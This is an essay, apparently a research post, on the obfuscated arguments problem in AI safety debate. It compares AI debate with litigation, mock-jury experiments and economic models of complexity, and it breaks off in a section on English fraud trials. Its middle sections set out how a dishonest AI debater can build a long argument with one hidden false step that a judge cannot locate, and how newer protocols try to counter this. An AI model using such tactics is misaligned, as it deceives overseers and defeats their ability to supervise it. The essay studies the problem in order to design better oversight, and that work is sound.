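# Strategic complexity in litigation as evidence on the obfuscated arguments problem

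## What the obfuscated arguments problem is and what a court case would have to show

The obfuscated arguments problem affects debate, a proposed AI safety method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. A dishonest debater can sometimes defend a false answer with an argument so long that neither the judge nor the opponent can find its few errors. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments in which people debated physics puzzles before judges who knew little physics.

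Courts have worried about a similar problem for far longer. A party to a lawsuit may gain by burying damaging facts under millions of pages, running up the other side's bills, or presenting accounts that no juror can follow. There are therefore real lawsuits, with large stakes and some determined liars, in which length might have kept false claims from being refuted. Whether any of them bears on AI debate depends on why length helped, and judging that requires a fairly exact understanding of the obfuscated arguments problem.

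### Why a short debate might settle a large question

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding the outputs that people rate highly. This method becomes unreliable when people can't tell a good output from a bad one, as with a proof of several thousand pages. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to find the faults. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training on many verdicts should push both systems towards whatever wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated whether this claim holds in any given setting as a question for experiments.

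"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Nobody lists everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. The debaters follow one line of attack and defence until one of them has no answer left.

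The full case for an answer is a tree of claims, support for each claim, objections to the support, replies to the objections and so on. The tree may be far too large for any person to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. If a capable opponent was free to choose any path and still found no false step on the one they chose, the judge has some reason to trust the branches that nobody visited.

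A counting problem shows how much work this can save. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and her opponent Bob thinks she is lying. Alice must also state how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong. Bob picks that half, and Alice must split it the same way. After twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

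Bob has to name the right half, because if he picks one in which Alice's count is correct, her lie goes undetected. The theoretical results in the 2018 proposal assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so they could always locate the error. Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate over an enormous mathematical proof, in which the critic says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. If the critic could say only that there was a mistake somewhere in the proof, the judge would have nothing specific to check.

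### What happened when people tried it

Barnes and Christiano used people as stand-ins for the AI systems. Members of the research team and hired contractors, who understood the physics, acted as debaters. The judges came from online crowdwork platforms, and the first ones judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then added a screening test that required judges to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they knew less physics than the debaters. The debates were about short puzzles with clear but surprising answers, such as what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer in any way that worked. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than nine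 times in ten after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters easily avoided scrutiny by dodging questions, pretending to misunderstand them, and steering the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded with a stricter format in which each side sets out separate claims, the other side objects, and the next round covers only one disputed claim.

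Dishonest debaters then began using ambiguous language. In the iceberg puzzle, as Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble inside it at one point, and the ice alone at another. Each claim looked sound to the judge in context, but the argument worked only because the meaning had changed.

Cross-examination dealt with this. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the supervisors save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since. If the opponent asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air, the copy cannot tell which answer would help its side. If it answers the same way each time, the honest debater attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.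 Nobody can copy a person, so for human debaters the team suggested having a colleague answer who had read the debate only up to that statement.

But cross-examination works by drawing out what the dishonest debater's words mean, which the debater has settled or ought to have settled. An obfuscated argument need not be evasive about meaning. Its author can define every term, answer every question consistently, and still not know which step is false. Barnes and Christiano found that their rules, even with all the repairs, left this problem unsolved.

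Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a question about jets of water from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, a law of fluid flow, to argue that one jet would reach farther than the other. The honest side was fairly sure that this was wrong, and had a simpler argument from the impossibility of perpetual motion, but could not identify the faulty step. Experts often know things through compact concepts and long practice, while an argument for a layperson has to proceed in small, explicit steps. Skill with the concepts may not help an expert find the one step that fails.

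Years before 2020, Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out that the best move for an honest debater might take more computation than the debater has. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create such situations on purpose. The evidence for this is thinner than later citations suggest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier work. Barnes was more cautious, telling Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this, but had made up a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that with practice a person could become good at it. When a reader of the original post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published examples, the reply was "Not systematically".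 The claim is best taken as the considered opinion of people experienced in these debates, without a measured success rate.

### How to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe for an obfuscated argument, the debater starts with an answer to defend, which may or may not be true, and picks a related subclaim. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the subclaim is false and the judge accepts it, it must help to prove the answer. It must also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these claims in the same way. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument contains many false assumptions from which a false conclusion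 easily follows.

A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Let F be the false conclusion and let A be some statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts:

(1) A

(2) if A, then F

In logic, an "if, then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To defend (1), the debater picks another even-odds statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". When A is true, both of these are true. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The debater defends (2) in the same way with a further statement C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each further round doubles the number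 of claims, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, of which still only one is false.

Some arithmetic, with the count rounded to 1,000, shows what a judge can learn by spot checks. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the argument is sound and that it has exactly one fatal error. Twenty steps chosen at random have a 20 in 1,000, or 2%, chance of including the error if it exists. Suppose all twenty turn out to be correct. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the argument is flawed becomes

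(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.495

The judge's suspicion has fallen from 50% to about 49.5%. To bring it below 5%, the judge would have to check 948 steps, and at that point a debate would add little. Barnes and Christiano similarly say that anyone who can make that many checks may as well have both sides write out their whole proofs and have a checker read them.

The trouble comes from the single decisive flaw more than from the length. Had the same argument been one that could fail only if a hundred of its steps were wrong, twenty random checks would have had about an 88% chance of hitting one of them, and twenty clean results would have cut the suspicion to about 11%. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate the difference with a claim that depends on what most of 99 published papers show. If a debater says that 50 of them support the claim,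 one bad paper reverses the majority and the critic has to check all 50. If the debater says that two thirds support it, the claim can be false only if many of those papers are bad, and one random check has a one in four chance of exposing a lie. (The newer debate protocols, theirs and that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, build on this difference.)

Barnes and Christiano illustrate an error that nobody can locate by asking whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, because it was made by multiplying two large primes, but finding them is extraordinarily hard. The honest debater can show that the factors exist without finding them, by running a known primality test and offering a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none greater than X, and therefore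 none. They choose X so that both claims look equally plausible. The honest debater knows that one claim must be false but cannot say which, because anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number by doing so repeatedly. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof about the primality test contains a mistake they cannot locate.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring RSA-2048. The judge could then take a failure to find a mistake in the proof as good evidence that it has none, but could infer nothing from a failure to find the factors. A judge who understood this could reject any argument that rests on failing to find something so hard to find.

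The physics arguments were more difficult because honest and dishonest cases looked alike. Honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step being right, so neither feature was enough to identify the dishonest debater. Two honest argument trees, drawn up for comparison, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the widest gap between the debaters was between near certainty and 96%. A judge would therefore often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who does not know the subject.

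### Four conditions for a court case

Irving and colleagues compared AI debate to a trial, where specialists explain technical matters to people who lack their training, and wrote that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. They also noted that each AI debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one, whereas a lawyer must argue for the client.

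In a civil case one party sues another, usually for money, and in a criminal case a prosecutor brings charges for the state. Before a civil trial, each party must hand relevant documents to the other in a stage called discovery (disclosure in England). At the trial, the fact-finder, either a jury or a judge sitting alone, decides what happened. Ordinary witnesses report what they saw or did. An expert witness, such as an accountant or an engineer, may also give opinions on technical questions, and in many courts each side hires its own experts.

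Earlier writing on debate and law looked mainly at the rules of evidence, which govern what a fact-finder may hear. One American rule lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the risk of confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. Such rules can shorten an argument, but they do not help anyone find the error in what remains.

Carried over to a courtroom, the definition that Barnes and Christiano give yields four conditions. A case is a true instance of an obfuscated argument only if it meets all of them:

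1. The conclusion is false, and the honest side has good reason to think so.
2. The error lies in a few of many steps.
3. Neither side can locate the error at an affordable cost.
4. The judge cannot tell the argument from a sound one of equal length, or infer anything from the failure to find a flaw.

The first condition requires knowing the truth from a source other than the verdict, since the verdict's soundness is in doubt. If an obfuscated argument succeeded completely, it would look like an ordinary win in the court record, so only lies that were later exposed can be studied. The second condition excludes a party who lied throughout, because checking a modest sample of the claims would then have revealed a lie.

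The third condition will probably exclude the most cases, because a company that has hidden its losses normally employs somebody who knows where they are. The word "affordable" also matters, since almost any flaw can be found with unlimited time and money. Finding the flaw has to take time and money out of proportion to what is at stake, for both sides. A case fails the condition if a journalist or a single diligent expert later found the flaw in a few weeks.

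The fourth condition concerns what the fact-finder may conclude when the opponent identifies no error. Jurors might reason that a rich opponent with two years to prepare and a team of accountants would have found an error if there were one. Sometimes that inference is sound, and the long argument deserves the credit it gets. The condition holds only where the inference is unsound, or where the honest side cannot justify it to the court. The RSA-2048 argument does not meet this condition, according to those who proposed it.

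When a fact-finder is left undecided, at 49.5%, the burden of proof determines which side wins. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so a standoff over a long and impenetrable defence ends in an acquittal. A debate needs a similar rule. Obfuscated arguments will win if an argument stands until somebody points out a flaw, but long true arguments will lose if a vague allegation of error is enough to defeat them. The burden of proof determines which of these mistakes a court makes more often, so interpreting a case requires knowing which side made the long argument.

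### Concealment, attrition and overload

Volume can also win by routes that leave one or more of the four conditions unmet.

A party wins by concealment when it knows where the damaging fact is and keeps it from the other side. For example, a manufacturer might hand over two million pages in discovery but withhold the memo in which its engineers admit the defect. (Including the memo among the two million pages would be a document dump instead.) Concealment does not meet the third condition, because one party could have gone straight to the error.

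A party wins by attrition when the other side runs out of money or time before the court reaches the truth. For example, a small supplier with a sound claim settles for a tenth of what the claim is worth because it cannot pay its lawyers for a third year. The court could have reached the truth if the case had continued, but only the supplier's opponent could afford to continue.

In a case of overload, someone has found the flaw, but the judge or jury cannot follow the refutation. For example, jurors in the tenth week of a trial might not understand an accountant who shows them exactly which entry is false.

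AI debate has defences against concealment and attrition that a court lacks. Barnes told Filan that one would probably want the two debaters to be copies of the same model. A copy knows roughly what its opponent knows and has roughly the same ability, so neither debater can conceal much or easily wear the other down. A lawsuit won by concealment or attrition is therefore weak evidence that debate would fail. Evidence of overload applies to debate more readily. Irving and colleagues worried about a debate of a hundred statements in which the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. But overload is a weakness of the judge, so a better judge or a clearer presentation can fix it. Neither helps against an obfuscated argument, because the other debater has no refutation to present.

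Real cases will often combine several obstacles to exposing a lie. A company may conceal one document, outspend its opponent in the fight over the rest, and then confuse the jury with what is left. If the missing document, an equal budget, or a fact-finder able to follow the evidence would have exposed the lie at the time, the case was not an obfuscated argument, even if the trial lasted for years.

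## What formal models predict about arguments too long to check

Two groups of theorists have studied whether a liar can win with an argument too long to check. Computer scientists look for rules under which an honest debater can win without doing far more work than a dishonest one. Economists ask when someone seeking approval gains by being hard to understand. Neither group was modeling trials, but their results give fairly definite predictions about when length should help a liar in court.

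### Writing the whole argument out

One defence against an obfuscated argument is to make its author write down every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that this can work. One debater writes out a complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent picks a step that it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and the result decides the debate.

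The main example is a language model that drafts contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Lawyers can't read a whole contract for each piece of training feedback. Under these rules they would read a few disputed sentences, however long the contract was.

The proof covers two requirements. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a true claim wins with probability at least c, which is above one half. Soundness means that a false claim opposed by an honest debater wins with probability at most s, which is below one half. Both limits must hold however much computing power the dishonest side has. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation and the judge needs very little. The number of human judgements stays fixed as the problem grows.

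Obfuscation fails under these rules because the opponent can predict how a person would judge each step. Checking the argument therefore takes about as much work as writing it, and the opponent will find any false step.

The drawback is the length of the written argument. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system may have learned shortcuts from an enormous amount of training data, and spelling them out in steps that people can judge might take far too long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full version has a million steps. If the debaters expand only the disputed step, the total falls to about 2,000. But if one of the original 1,000 steps is false and nobody knows which, the opponent can't tell which one to expand, and finding the error may again take a million steps.

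The same essay considers a trap for a dishonest debater who denies that a huge number has prime factors, as in the RSA-2048 example. The opponent could multiply two secret primes together and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the result. If the copy makes the same claim about this number, the opponent can expose the lie by revealing the factors. This works only for problems that somebody can make up together with their answers, and there are hard problems for which nobody can do that.

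### Letting the opponent doubt without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose another approach, prover-estimator debate, which keeps the short, branching form of argument. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true, and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim and ends with the judge ruling on one small claim. Bob is like a programmer reviewing a huge codebase who can't find the bug but can say there probably is one and ask for more tests.

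Alice can earn rewards at three stages. At the start she receives a small amount proportional to the probability Bob assigns to her answer. After each split, she gains if Bob's figures for the parts contradict his earlier figure for the whole in the direction she named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. At the end she gains or loses according to the gap between Bob's last figure and the judge's ruling. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The available reward grows each round by a factor ρ, which the designers choose in advance.

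In a debate with one split and ρ set at 4, the rewards at the three stages are at most 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose Alice says that most of 12 studies show that a drug works, and she is right because eight of them do. If Bob agrees with everything, Alice receives 1/16.

Suppose Bob says instead that her claim is certainly false. If he then gives honest figures for the 12 studies, they contradict what he said about the majority, and Alice collects 1/4. He could avoid the contradiction by saying that two of the eight favourable studies are unsound, though he can't say which. That would leave six out of 12, which is not a majority. But he must then give each of the eight a 75% chance of being sound, when all of them are. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. The judge reads the study and agrees with her, so she again collects 1/4, which is more than Bob would have lost by telling the truth.

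Now suppose that Alice offers a chain of 100 steps, all of which must be true, and that exactly one is false. The judge needs a day to check a step, and neither debater knows which one fails. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99% likely to be true. These figures are consistent, because he is claiming that there is one false step somewhere. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average she gains

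0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying that 99% is too high works no better. The obfuscated argument earns Alice nothing, and Bob never has to find the flaw.

A problem arises when all 100 steps are true and Bob still says that one is false. Alice then gains 0.01 whichever step she picks, which is slightly more than the zero a liar would get but much less than the 0.06 she would get if Bob agreed with her. Bob therefore does better by denying a true argument than by accepting it.

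### Which true arguments lose

The difference between the drug claim and the chain is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Let z be the true answers to the subclaims, and M(z) the conclusion that follows from them. Let z′ be a random set of answers in which each individual answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε

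For an argument to be stable, small doubts about its parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. In the drug example, a one-in-four doubt about each favourable study is enough to overturn the majority with certainty, so the argument is stable for ρ = 4. In the true chain, a one-in-a-hundred doubt about each step is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ has to be at least 100.

The first preprint, from 2025, defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as above.

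For a debate with d levels of splitting, the corrected theorem gives two guarantees:

- Completeness: if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: whatever Alice does, some strategy for Bob holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions that she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

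The first guarantee allows the assumptions to fail on a small share of questions. The second does not require stability, so fragile arguments can't help a liar even when Bob can't find their flaws. But Bob's computation grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so the second guarantee is practical only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

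A true argument loses if it depends on too many steps all being right, or if the honest debater doesn't know the answers to its parts. The designers could allow the 100-step chain by raising ρ to 100. But developers would then have to run about 100 debates to get a useful training signal, about as many as they would need if Bob picked steps at random. For mathematical proofs, where such chains are common, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the steps instead.

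They also expect legal arguments, like those in empirical science, to be stable for small values of ρ, because many uncertain pieces of evidence support the conclusion. This is more plausible for a case with ten independent eyewitnesses than for one that rests on financial accounts in which a single false entry turns a loss into a profit. A plaintiff must also usually prove every element of a claim, so even a case with plenty of evidence may fail if the evidence for one element is weak.

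The evidence must be independent as well as plentiful. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a proof that a stable argument is always possible given enough independent evidence, but leaves open whether people can tell when evidence is independent. For example, five witnesses who all relied on the same faulty report would look like strong support but provide very little.

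### Whether this solves the original problem

In comments on that 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions recursively. The original difficulty was distinguishing honest long arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always have stopped liars by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that would have excluded honest arguments too. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

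Jacob Pfau, a researcher who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes to explain. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatened only completeness, but that the result should significantly change the views of most other people who knew of the problem. Barnes confirmed that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness. Irving agreed with her original objection and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation.

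Barnes's objection still applies after the 2026 correction. Her comment that stability excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate referred to the old definition. Such arguments now qualify if ρ is large enough, but long ones still take a lot of computation. The practical question is how often a true answer has a stable argument behind it. Barnes thought that the honest side in Barnes and Christiano's human debates might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Trial histories can show whether the people who eventually exposed a lie needed one fragile chain of reasoning or had several separate ways to reach the truth.

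Similar limits appear in methods that use no opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. They show how a weak checker can question a single untrusted system instead, provided the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small share of its human judgements are wrong. To change the result, a dishonest system has to falsify more than that share, which makes random checks effective. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, tested a faster method on computations with up to 67 million calls to a simple program that stood in for the human judge. The checker typically needed about 76 calls.

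Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every computation, because a single wrong answer can decide the result of some computations. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), researchers have so far avoided this limit only by assuming an honest opponent or a robust computation. A lawsuit over a million documents might therefore be easy to check if its outcome depends on a broad pattern, but very hard if it depends on a single unknown entry.

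### Stalling before an impatient judge

In prover-estimator debate, the judge waits until the debaters have reached a small claim. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) instead models debaters who take turns revealing facts to a judge who stops after hearing N from each side. The paper assumes that nobody lies about a fact, because an opponent would point out the lie and the judge would confirm it. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the possibility that a debater chose it to mislead.

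If the right answer depends on no more than N facts, an honest debater can reveal all of them and win. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. Claims that require a long list of facts to all be true are the most vulnerable to this failure, because the honest side has to establish every fact while the dishonest side only has to avoid helping.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Until someone mentions one of them, the two cancel out and don't affect the judge's estimate. Once the debater reveals the problem, the judge's confidence in the true answer collapses, and the honest side has to use a turn, or sometimes several, to reveal the solution. If the judge will hear 20 facts from each side and each distraction takes four facts to answer, five distractions use up all of the honest side's facts.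 Similarly, a lawyer can point out in one sentence that a key email has the wrong date, while the innocent explanation may require a technician, a server log and an hour of testimony.

In this model the honest side knows the answer to every distraction and lacks only the time to give it. Stalling is therefore a form of overload, and a judge who allowed more time would defeat it. Kovařík and Carey also suggest that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if its outcome depends heavily on who speaks last.

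### When a sender gains from complexity

Economists usually assume a more suspicious audience that knows the speaker has chosen what to present and how. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models a sender who wants a receiver's approval, much as the issuer of a financial product wants a high rating from an agency.

The sender's product is good with probability p and bad otherwise, and only the sender knows which. The sender describes it in a report and chooses how complex to make the report. There is a natural level of complexity at which a good product is cheapest to describe. The receiver sees how complex the report is and decides how well to understand it, which costs more when the report is complex. This effort gives the receiver an imperfect impression of the product, and the receiver approves if the impression is good enough. Approving a bad product costs the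 receiver ω_v, and rejecting a good one costs ω_r. The receiver leans towards approval from the start if

(1 − p)ω_v < pω_r

and towards rejection if the inequality is the other way round.

A sender with a bad product can copy anything a sender with a good one does, so both choose the same complexity and the receiver can infer nothing from it. They could both choose any of many levels. Perez-Richet and Prady focus on the level that good senders prefer, because bad senders must match it or reveal that their product is bad.

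When the receiver leans towards rejection, the sender never makes the report more complex than its natural level, and may make it simpler. When the receiver leans towards approval, the sender sometimes makes it more complex than necessary. Poor understanding makes the receiver rely more on what they believed beforehand. A receiver who leans towards approval then rejects only a product that looks very bad, and one who leans towards rejection approves only a product that looks very good.

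A calculation based on their example with normally distributed impressions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the two kinds of error are equally costly. After a simple report, a good product makes an average impression of 0.8 and a bad one −0.8. After a complicated report the averages are 0.4 and −0.4. The standard deviation is always 1. The chances of approval are then:

| Receiver's initial belief that the product is good | Report | Good product approved | Bad product approved |
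|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | simple | 95% | 53% |
| 80% | complicated | 98% | 91% |
| 20% | simple | 47% | 5% |
| 20% | complicated | 9% | 2% |

With a trusting receiver, complexity nearly doubles the bad product's chances and slightly improves the good product's. With a sceptical receiver, it ruins the good product's chances, so good senders keep their reports simple and bad senders must do the same. Complexity helps good senders with a trusting receiver only because the receiver understands the product fairly poorly even from a simple report. If the receiver could understand it much better, a good sender would benefit from being clear. Complicating a report also has drawbacks that the table leaves out and that may outweigh the benefit.

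Applied to a criminal trial, the model predicts that the prosecution should simplify its case, because the burden of proof makes the jury sceptical of it, while the defence may gain from complexity. In a civil trial, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, and the jury's initial lean may depend more on what it thinks of the parties. The analogy is loose because the model has only one sender, while a trial has two who can each try to undo the other's work.

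The debate models support a similar prediction, since a judge who lets an argument stand until somebody finds a flaw in effect leans towards acceptance. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express a general doubt, and Alice then needs an argument that holds up despite it. Such an argument may need more studies or witnesses than a fragile one. A court that responds to complexity with strict time limits could therefore cut the overlapping evidence that makes a true case robust.

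### How a court differs from the models

The guarantees of prover-estimator debate apply to average results over many debates. In the example of the false 100-step chain, Alice gains a little 99 times in 100, and the rare large loss deters her only because training repeats the game. A court usually decides a dispute once, and it has no practical way to reward parties for stating accurate probabilities.

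Both debaters must also have access to the same knowledge. When a commenter on the 2025 post asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that the theory requires Bob to know what Alice knows. Letting Bob see Alice's reasoning might achieve this if the two systems are similar, but not if Alice is a much stronger model. Opposing litigants don't start with the same knowledge, because they have different documents and memories.

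Courts can partly offset this difference by ordering parties to hand over documents, a power none of these models includes. Discovery can let one side find a flaw that only the other knew about, though the search may be so expensive that a party can again gain an advantage from the volume of material.

Courts can also punish lying, which makes concealment riskier than in a model where the liar only loses the argument. Perjury laws should therefore deter a witness who knows that a statement is false, but they protect much less against an obfuscated argument, because its author may not know which step is false.

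The models also mostly leave out unequal budgets. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can always respond because the theory allows it somewhat more computation than the prover. Courts don't guarantee that a small plaintiff has more money than the company it is suing, so the company can still win by attrition.

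## Experiments on jurors, complexity and hidden flaws

How much a liar gains from length depends partly on how the judge reacts to it. Kovařík and Carey assumed a naive judge, while Perez-Richet and Prady assumed a fully suspicious audience. To study how ordinary people react, psychologists have run mock trials and questioned real jurors, and economists have used laboratory games in which one player can hide information from another.

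### Which side complexity helps

Horowitz, ForsterLee and Brolly (1996) showed jury-eligible adults a videotape of a complex civil trial, in versions that varied the amount of information and the difficulty of the witnesses' language. When more plaintiffs sued, jurors blamed the defendant less, even though the evidence pointed the other way. Difficult language affected the damages jurors awarded but not what they remembered. They matched awards to the injuries only when the trial had both less information and simpler language.

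Hearing many claims therefore helped the defendant in that experiment, but complexity doesn't always favour the defendant. In *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001) played versions of another civil trial to 120 mock jurors. When the evidence clearly favoured the plaintiffs, technical language helped them because it made their witnesses more credible. When the evidence was ambiguous, jurors tried harder, recalling more facts and thinking of more alternative explanations, but those explanations were poorer and relied on weaker evidence.

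In a third experiment, complexity increased the plaintiffs' compensation. Horowitz and Bordens (2002), in *The effects of jury size, evidence complexity, and note taking*, divided 567 people into juries of six or twelve and showed them a trial with either one plaintiff or four. The four plaintiffs received the most compensation from six-person juries that took no notes.

Perez-Richet and Prady's model predicts that complexity favours whichever side the audience already leans towards. That could explain the first two results if jurors start out suspicious of people who sue, as interviews suggest, and clear evidence then wins them over. But these experiments varied the evidence, not the jurors' starting beliefs, so they don't test the prediction. They do make it hard to claim that complexity generally helps liars, or even defendants.

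### Real trials, notes and questions

Mock trials are also much shorter than the cases that worry lawyers. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries. Two thirds used mock juries, which typically had 30 minutes to reach a verdict. Even the unusually long recording in *The consolidation of plaintiffs* (Horowitz and Bordens, 2000) lasted five to six hours.

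A field experiment published in *Law and Human Behavior* in 1994 covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in American courts. The researchers randomly assigned whether jurors could take notes and whether they could submit written questions for witnesses. From judges' questionnaire answers, they identified three kinds of complexity: difficult evidence, difficult law and a large quantity of information. None was significantly related to how often judge and jury agreed on the verdict. Allowing questions helped jurors most with difficult evidence and law.

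This is more reassuring about juries than about the accuracy of verdicts. The researchers assigned the notes and questions at random, but they couldn't do the same with complexity, and complex cases may differ from simple ones in other ways. Agreement between judge and jury also doesn't show that a verdict is accurate, because they would still agree if a long false case misled them both.

The timing of legal instructions can matter too. *Nominal and interactive groups* (Bourgeois, Horowitz and colleagues, 1995) reports that in simulated civil trials, jurors who learned the relevant law before hearing the evidence distinguished between plaintiffs when awarding damages, even without a group discussion, while those who learned it afterwards did not. The jurors who heard the law first presumably knew which facts to look for.

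Complaints from real jurors suggest that lawyers cause part of the problem. In the early 1990s, an American Bar Association committee published surveys of jurors from complex federal and state cases. According to *Evidentiary Tactics* (Imwinkelried and Schlueter, 2004), the main complaint about the lawyers, by a wide margin, was that they had swamped the jury with information, especially exhibits. The surveys collected complaints, so they can't show whether the jurors who felt swamped reached worse verdicts.

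Imwinkelried and Schlueter advise lawyers to choose a single theory of the case and present only the best evidence for it. That should reduce overload, but a lawyer who cuts five witnesses to one also makes the case easier to overturn.

### When jurors can't follow the experts

In *Complex scientific testimony* (1996), Cooper and colleagues tested what jurors do when they can't judge the substance of a claim. Mock jurors heard two scientists discuss whether exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had caused a plaintiff's colon cancer. They varied the strength of an expert's credentials and the difficulty of the testimony. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was very difficult. When the testimony was simpler, jurors relied mainly on what the expert said.

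Greene (2009) explains in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* that a follow-up using the same case found a similar effect for signs of bias. Jurors who couldn't understand the testimony decided whether to believe the expert based on how much the expert earned and how often they appeared in court, while jurors who understood it ignored both facts.

Interviews give a more favourable picture of jurors. Greene describes a study of 55 jurors from seven trials. Those who struggled with technical evidence checked whether it was complete and consistent, and turned to better-informed fellow jurors. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since people can make a sensible effort to understand something, fail, and then look at the speaker's qualifications.

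These findings matter for obfuscated arguments because the honest expert may have no specific error to show the jury. Suppose an engineer is sure that a 300-step calculation is wrong but can't say where. The jury can only compare the engineer's reputation with that of the opposing expert. Two copies of the same AI model would have the same reputation, so this comparison wouldn't help.

Jurors may also misunderstand what to do if they remain undecided. Greene cites an experiment in which adults eligible for jury service answered questions after hearing legal instructions. About 80% recognised what a plaintiff had to prove to establish liability, but only 31% knew which side should win if the evidence was equally balanced. Jurors who don't know that rule may decide such a case by which party they like.

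### The Maxwell simulation

In England, doubts about juries have centred on fraud trials. In *Members of the jury*, Honess and Charman (2002) trace some of the concern to well-known acquittals, such as those of Kevin and Ian Maxwell, whose father, the publisher Robert Maxwell, had taken money from his companies' pension funds. In 1998 the Home Office asked for views on replacing the traditional jury in serious fraud cases.

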